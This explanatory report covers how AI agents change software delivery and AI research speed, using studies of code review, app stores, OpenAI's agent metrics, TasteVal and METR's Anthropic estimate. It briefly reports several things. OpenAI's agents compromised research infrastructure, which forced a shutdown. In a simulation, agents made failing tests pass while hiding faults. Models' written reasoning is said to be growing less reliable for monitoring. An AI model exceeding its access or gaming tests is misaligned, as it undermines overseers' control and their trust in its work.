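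These revert rates are rough. Kraishan counted any commit that looked like a revert and touched the file the pull request had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone other people's work. Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the riskiest for themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether agent-written code needs more rewriting later. Kraishan found that it needed no more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Pandita, Devanbu and Izadi (2026) examined about 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that people rewrote or removed agent code more often than human code. About 3% of the agents' changes contained a pattern associated with security flaws, compared with 4.6% of people's changes, but the share was 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were much larger than the rest.

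Agents have improved greatly since mid-2025, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best agents. The business-software company's records run until April 2026. As AI came to write about 90% of its changes, the share of changes that were reverted fell slightly. But He and colleagues warn that the revert rate would not reflect unnoticed faults or code that had become harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than new features, and they could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

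### Automating the review

Some developers think the queue is temporary, because AI can also review code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads and found sharp disagreement. Some writers argue that agents can check their own work or hand it to an AI reviewer. Others worry that programmers will stop understanding their own software, because many of them learn it by reading one another's changes.

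Review is a capacity limit, so automation could in principle remove it. At the business-software company that He and colleagues studied, automated tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the study period, up from about 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

This made the company faster overall. The 90th-percentile time to finish a change rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed human reviewers, who had not caught up. Whether this is a real saving depends on how many faults the automated reviewers miss, and the revert rate is the main evidence so far.

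Public projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

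Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from 2025. Usually a single developer reviewed the code, and nobody else on the project saw it.

Code reviews are also getting lighter in projects without agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. If a company's reviews speed up after it adopts agents, the cause could therefore be a general trend.

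Bhati's more basic objection is that when one model writes a change and another approves it, the approval may not be independent evidence that the change works, because the two may make the same mistakes. Making people read every line would limit output to the speed of human reading. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk. A correction to the documentation might need only an automated check, while a change to a payment system might need security scans, approval from the engineers responsible for that code and a trial release to a few users.

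Agents can also help with the steps after review. In Alenezi's simulation, agents that wrote tests, repaired failed builds and handled releases shortened change lead time by 8% to 22% in both the weaker and the stronger team. But more faults reached the stronger team's users, because an agent that gets a failing test to pass may hide the fault the test caught. If the same happens in real teams, they will need to check automated repairs as carefully as new code.

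### From release to use

Software must also reach users, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people find it: the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for open-source programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, risen more mildly on Google Play, and barely changed on SourceForge.

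The economists used ratings and downloads to estimate total use of new apps in their first three months, and found no rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are not very good or people need more time to find and adopt them.

Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses. Companies can require their staff to use a new program, so finding users should be less of an obstacle there. Chen and Stratton's records cover some of this software, and in those companies the gain had shrunk before the code reached users.

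## AI research inside AI companies

Companies that build AI models probably have the best chance of using AI to shorten the whole path from idea to product. Their product is software, and their researchers are skilled programmers who can use the company's strongest models before customers can. A better model can also help build its successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

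Part of the work still depends on physical hardware. A researcher with an idea, such as a better way to choose training data, tests it on a small model and then on larger ones. If the idea works in a small model but fails in a larger one, the researcher has to start again. The company combines the successful ideas in a large training run, which can use thousands of specialised processors (GPUs) for weeks or months. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives scores, followed by safety tests and release.

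### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures agents' working time rather than their output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

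Experiments per researcher also reached their highest level in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Agents' success rate on their tasks rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

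In November the company published a second set of figures, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main changes.

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
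| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

These success rates, which count only tasks that agents finished without help, varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code to serve models to users.

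To see how these success rates affect time saved, suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task anyway. Delegating would then save 6% of the researcher's time on average at a 23% success rate, and 29% at a 46% success rate. At the October rates, it would save 62% on monitoring and 8% on serving code. Actual savings may be larger, since a failed attempt can still be useful.

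Better agents may not account for all of the improvement since March. OpenAI says the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Such estimates may be unreliable, since METR's programmers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

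These figures all measure activity, task success or opinion, not how long an idea takes to become part of a better model. The closest evidence may be that researchers now ask one another for less help. Several teams that held office hours to fix colleagues' broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A researcher who gets an immediate answer from an agent doesn't have to wait for the next session. This probably shortens projects, though OpenAI hasn't published by how much.

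### Computing power as a bottleneck

OpenAI calls computing power another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose testing an idea takes two days of coding, five days of running on GPUs and one day of analysis. If agents make the coding and analysis four times faster, the test takes 5.75 days instead of eight. If the researcher instead halves the GPU time by choosing experiments better, the test takes 5.5 days. Both improvements together cut it to 3.25 days.

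The November data suggest that this limit may already matter. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, while use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had risen about as steeply as agent use.

A shortage of GPUs would produce this pattern, but so would researchers running larger or better-chosen experiments. The number of experiments therefore can't show whether research has sped up.

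Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains why code output is also hard to interpret. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every unit of other work needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work, which would need only twice as much code. If code output rises by much more than that, either the other work doesn't limit research so strictly or much of the extra code adds little to the research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

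#### Choosing experiments well

If GPUs are scarce, a model that finds a good answer in fewer GPU hours is as useful as faster hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. Each model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one GPU for up to 40 hours.

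The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 GPU hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

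Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of the GPU time used, have shown no sign of a similar acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The recent gains therefore come mainly from reaching a good result sooner, rather than from reaching a much better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that real research is messier than their tasks, which came with a quick, reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had kept the scoring method, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

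The test also covers only part of a researcher's judgement. The models did not choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required invention. The best experts had a clear advantage because they first measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a company, mistaking random variation for improvement could waste a much larger training run.

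Efficiency on a single GPU may not carry over to a large cluster. A researcher who gets a result in half the time can learn from it and run another round. Having twice as many GPUs lets the researcher run more experiments at once, but without learning from one before starting the next. Companies run experiments both ways, so the effect of better choices on their schedules is uncertain.

Anthropic has tested how well models judge whole research proposals, a task closer to choosing a problem. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, at 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

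### When safety work sets the pace

AI research can also stall for reasons unrelated to coding or GPUs. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, because of early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. GPU use for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed GPUs, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total GPU use therefore stayed almost level, and someone tracking only that total would have missed the delay to the company's most advanced project.

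Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people are in their monitoring of models. Pachocki is concerned that the written reasoning people use to check models is becoming less reliable. Checking models could then slow AI development much as trials slow drug development, though companies might release models without waiting.

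### Whether new models arrive sooner

Release dates are public, so they offer a rough check on whether the whole cycle is getting shorter.

| Developer | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 33 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 29 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, about September 2026 | 13 months |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Gemini 2.0, December 2024 | 12 months |
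| Google | Gemini 2.0, December 2024 | Gemini 3, November 2025 | 11 months |

The time between model generations has fallen sharply at OpenAI but hardly changed across Google's first three. Smaller updates now come even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released at least five versions of its Opus model between November 2025 and October 2026, compared with two in the twelve months before.

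These intervals are weak evidence of faster research because companies decide what to call a new generation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o and several reasoning models, some of which it could have called GPT-5. Companies can also improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning instead of training one from scratch. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o was the base for OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini. Competition, more staff and much more computing power would also have brought releases closer together, even without AI's help.

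More importantly, the gap between releases measures throughput, not how long each model takes to develop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-5.5, released in 2026, was the result of two years of research. If every model took two years and a new one came out every three months, Little's law implies that eight would be in progress at once. Work on GPT-5.5 also began before today's agents existed, so its two-year development is weak evidence of how long a model started now will take. AI companies don't generally publish when they start work on a model or how long its training takes.

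Google does not seem to have published research figures comparable to OpenAI's. In May 2025, however, it reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1% by finding a faster way to do a common calculation. Google also said the system reduced the time needed to optimise such calculations from weeks to days.

#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

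Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its staff and internal data, which led to the best outside estimate of whether AI is speeding up the development of better models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025.

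Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. At that pace, an improvement that used to take a year would take a little over six months. This measure comes closer to end-to-end time than any figure OpenAI has published, but it covers only clearly defined tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which goes further than the benchmark result.

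The estimate depends heavily on how METR does the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analysis choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

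METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, possibly including a move to larger models, which could raise scores once without speeding up later improvements. METR had no comparison group of similar research teams working without AI.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

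According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic also estimates, according to The Rundown AI, that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research work by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by how long people would take to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Like OpenAI's success rates, it measures how much work AI does, and a company could hand a quarter of its research work to AI without releasing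 a better model any sooner.
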